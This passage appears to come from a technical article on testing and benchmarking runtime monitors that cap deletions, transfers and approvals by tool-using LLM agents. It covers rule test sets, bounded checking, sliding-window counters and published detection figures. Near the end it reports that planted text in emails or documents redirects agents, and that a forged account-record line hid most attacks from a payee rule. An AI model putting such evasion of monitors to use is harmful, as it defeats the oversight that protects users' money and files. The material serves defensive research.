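| bulk call | delete x, y and z in one call | deny | counting calls instead of files |

The parallel transfers have different amounts so that a failure can't come from merging equal ones. In AWS's example with a threshold of 3,000, by contrast, the monitor would wrongly allow the third transfer of 1,000 if the rule merged equal amounts, left out the current request, or used > instead of ≥. A wrongly allowed transfer therefore wouldn't show which error occurred. An author can also check the test set by deliberately putting each error into the rule and confirming that the matching row fails.

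The window test needs exact times. MonPoly reads them from the log file, so a rule author can place a transfer exactly on the edge of the window. AWS's hosted service uses its own clock, so the author can only test on either side of the edge, for example at 59 and 61 minutes.

Some rows test the service as well as the rule. InfoQ reports that AWS's open-source interpreter for Dogwood is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production. The interpreter can check a rule's arithmetic, but only tests on the hosted service can show which events it records for a denied call or how it handles parallel calls. AWS notes that a response event appears shortly after the call completes, so a script that tests a rule about responses may give different results from run to run unless it waits for that event.

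The test set should also include every tool that can delete a file or move money. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a program sorted tools into classes by looking for certain words in their names. When checked against hand labels for 54 tools, it missed two of the nine financial tools, so a spending cap based on it would ignore payments through those two. An earlier version took "ack" as a sign of approval, so it misread 595 calls to tools for the messaging app Slack as approvals because "slack" contains those letters.

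The study generated further tests by changing a run in ways that have a known effect on the verdict. For example, adding an unrelated event must leave the verdict unchanged, while moving a required event out of the time window must change it. MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. One of the changes was to duplicate an event, which needs care when a rule counts events. The count should stay the same if the log contains the same deletion twice under one call ID, but it must rise if the agent deletes the file a second time, because the new call has its own ID.

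### What an author can prove before deployment

Tests cover only the runs that someone thought of. AWS argues that controlling agents through policies works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agents. Cedar suits this kind of reasoning because each decision depends on a single request, so an analysis tool can treat the request's fields as unknowns and search for a request that one policy permits and another forbids. A Dogwood decision also depends on a history of any length, and Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on that history.

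An author could still analyze the rest of a Dogwood policy by treating each temporal condition as an unknown "true" or "false". If no combination of these values produces a conflict, the policy has none. But a conflict that the analysis finds may be impossible in practice. Suppose one rule forbids more than ten deletions in an hour and another forbids more than eight in a day. Any request that breaks the hourly limit also breaks the daily one, because every deletion in the last hour is also in the last day. The hourly rule therefore never changes a decision, but the analysis would still include the case where a request breaks only the hourly limit.

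The same argument works for sums of positive amounts but fails if refunds reduce the total. A $500 refund in the morning could put the daily total below the total for the past hour, so the hourly cap would matter.

Arithmetic can also show that two rules conflict. Suppose one rule permits a deletion only after three approvals in the session, and another forbids a third call to the approval tool. Each rule works on its own, but together they block every deletion, because the number of approvals can't be both at least three and at most two.

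*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* proposes checking Datalog policies for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, but notes that these checks aren't always complete for recursive policies. No method can decide, for every pair of recursive programs, whether they agree on every possible history.

Bounded checking is a practical substitute that tries every run up to a fixed length and compares the rule's verdicts with those of a simple reference program, such as a loop that keeps a total. Suppose each step can be one of four calls, with two possible outcomes and four possible gaps since the previous call. That gives 32 choices per step and 32 + 32² + 32³ + 32⁴ = 1,082,400 runs of up to four calls. If each run requires one new decision, a monitor that makes 24,000 decisions per second would need about 45 seconds.

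Four calls are enough to exceed a limit of two deletions and show what happens next. Exceeding a limit of 100 would take at least 101 calls, and there are far too many possible runs of that length to list. If the limit is a setting in the rule, the author can lower it to two for the check. Testing with the lower limit misses errors that depend on large values, such as a total that overflows its number type, so those need separate tests.

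### Recomputing a total or updating it

A rule that recomputes a whole-run total reads one event at the first call, two at the second, and so on. Over 10,000 calls, this comes to

1 + 2 + … + 10,000 = 50,005,000 events.

A running total needs only 10,000 updates, but a crash or a bug can make it differ from the log. Recomputing the total from the log after every 1,000 calls would catch the mismatch and add only 55,000 reads.

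A sliding total must drop old amounts as well as add new ones. With no cap in force, the total of completed transfers in the trace over the last 60 minutes changes as follows.

| Minute | Amounts that expire | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | none | $100 | $200 |
| 58 | none | $300 | $500 |
| 61 | $100 and $100 | $300 | $600 |
| 62 | none | $200 | $800 |

Each transfer enters the total once and leaves it at most once, so 10,000 transfers need at most 20,000 updates. But the monitor has to store the time and amount of every transfer still in the window. Suppose the window is 60 minutes and an agent makes a single $500 transfer, at either minute 0 or minute 58. The total at minute 59 is $500 in both cases, but it should fall to zero at minute 60 in the first case and minute 118 in the second. A monitor that stored only the total couldn't tell when to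 reduce it. A fixed window or a token bucket needs to store only one number and one time.

If a window holds too many events to store, the monitor can keep one subtotal for each minute. An hourly limit then needs 61 subtotals, however many calls the agent makes. The monitor keeps the oldest subtotal until everything in it has expired, so it counts some transfers for up to a minute too long, which can only make the limit slightly stricter.

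The monitor can discard more records for other aggregates. For a sliding maximum, it can drop every earlier transfer of $300 or less when a $300 transfer arrives, because the new one will stay in the window longer. For a count of distinct deleted files, it needs only the latest deletion time for each file.

VeriMon is an MFOTL monitor with a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. Basin and colleagues explain that it computes a finite table for each part of a formula, listing the values that make that part true. It evaluates "and" by joining two tables, and "and not" by removing from the first table the rows that match the second. VeriMon restricts negation because a condition such as "not a known payee" would, on its own, need an infinite table.

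In the $600 hourly cap, the table for the part that begins with `ONCE` has a row for each transfer in the window, and `SUM` adds up the amounts. The monitor must keep the information behind each row until the transfer leaves the window, so the formal notation still requires storage. The proof covers the monitor but not the author's formula. A team can therefore use VeriMon as a reference for a faster, hand-written counter by running both on the same log and comparing their verdicts.

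According to InfoQ, evaluation time in Dogwood can depend on the length of the event log. AWS publishes how long each temporal evaluation takes, so a rule author can make 10, 100 and then 1,000 calls in one session and see whether that time grows.

FORGE's developers hope to reuse earlier results in long sessions, but this needs extra bookkeeping, so a short session may run faster without it.

### What the published measurements cover

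*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured FORGE's speed on an airline customer-service benchmark. In the live test, GPT-5.2 worked on eight tasks, with up to 32 agents running at once. With 32 agents, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's code. The second figure includes the time to send the request and receive the answer.

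In a separate replay test, the researchers sent 998 recorded requests from 128 sessions to the monitor, repeating the set 100 times in each trial. FORGE made about 24,000 decisions per second. The event record stayed fixed, so this figure excludes the work of adding new events, which a live counter has to do.

None of the airline rules printed in the paper counts or sums anything over the agent's history. The only sum it prints, the cap on unscanned edits, comes from a case study without speed measurements. The benchmark's sessions were also short, averaging fewer than eight requests. Even a rule that recomputed its total at every request would read only 36 events in total over eight requests, so fast results on this benchmark are weak evidence of speed in a session with 10,000 calls.

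The retail half of the benchmark has rules that act as limits of one. For example, after an order's items are successfully modified, FORGE blocks any further modification of that order. Enforcing such a rule only requires checking for an earlier change. Fifteen of the 153 calls that FORGE denied in the retail tests were attempts to change an order that an earlier action had locked.

The benchmark's written policies also set a numeric limit of one tool call at a time. FORGE's rules didn't enforce this limit, and the benchmark didn't score it. With FORGE running, 34% of the airline turns that contained tool calls had more than one. The improvement in airline task success from 74.7% to 81.5% is therefore not evidence about that limit.

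*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded runs to measure how many attacks its rules would flag. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or documents is meant to redirect an agent, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless individually. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments.

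| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action they recognized as risky, whatever came before it. A more specific rule, which flagged bank transfers to payees that hadn't appeared in earlier account data, reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. One planted line that looked like an account record hid 94% of the attacks this rule had caught. Accepting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made stopped this attack without reducing detection. A count of approvals needs the same protection, because a forged approval would raise it.

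Only one of the study's 14 policies counted anything, and none computed a sum. The counting policy allowed at most two operations of a device within six hours. On a hand-written log with operations at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, MonPoly correctly reported only the operation at hour 5 as a violation. It also gave the right verdicts for this policy on 200 generated runs, including cases at the window's edge. These results are good evidence that MonPoly counts correctly, but they don't show how often a rate limit would stop an attack or block legitimate work.

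In the study's speed tests, MonPoly processed about 430,000 to 450,000 events per second on enlarged copies of the STAC log, using 8–14 MB of memory. The rules in those tests only checked for earlier approvals, so the speed figures don't measure counting either.

The AgentDojo recordings keep the order of the calls and their arguments, so researchers could already use them to test limits on a whole run. They can't test an hourly cap with either AgentDojo or STAC, because neither records when each call happened. The study proposes a standard set of twelve fields for future recordings, including a timestamp and a session ID.
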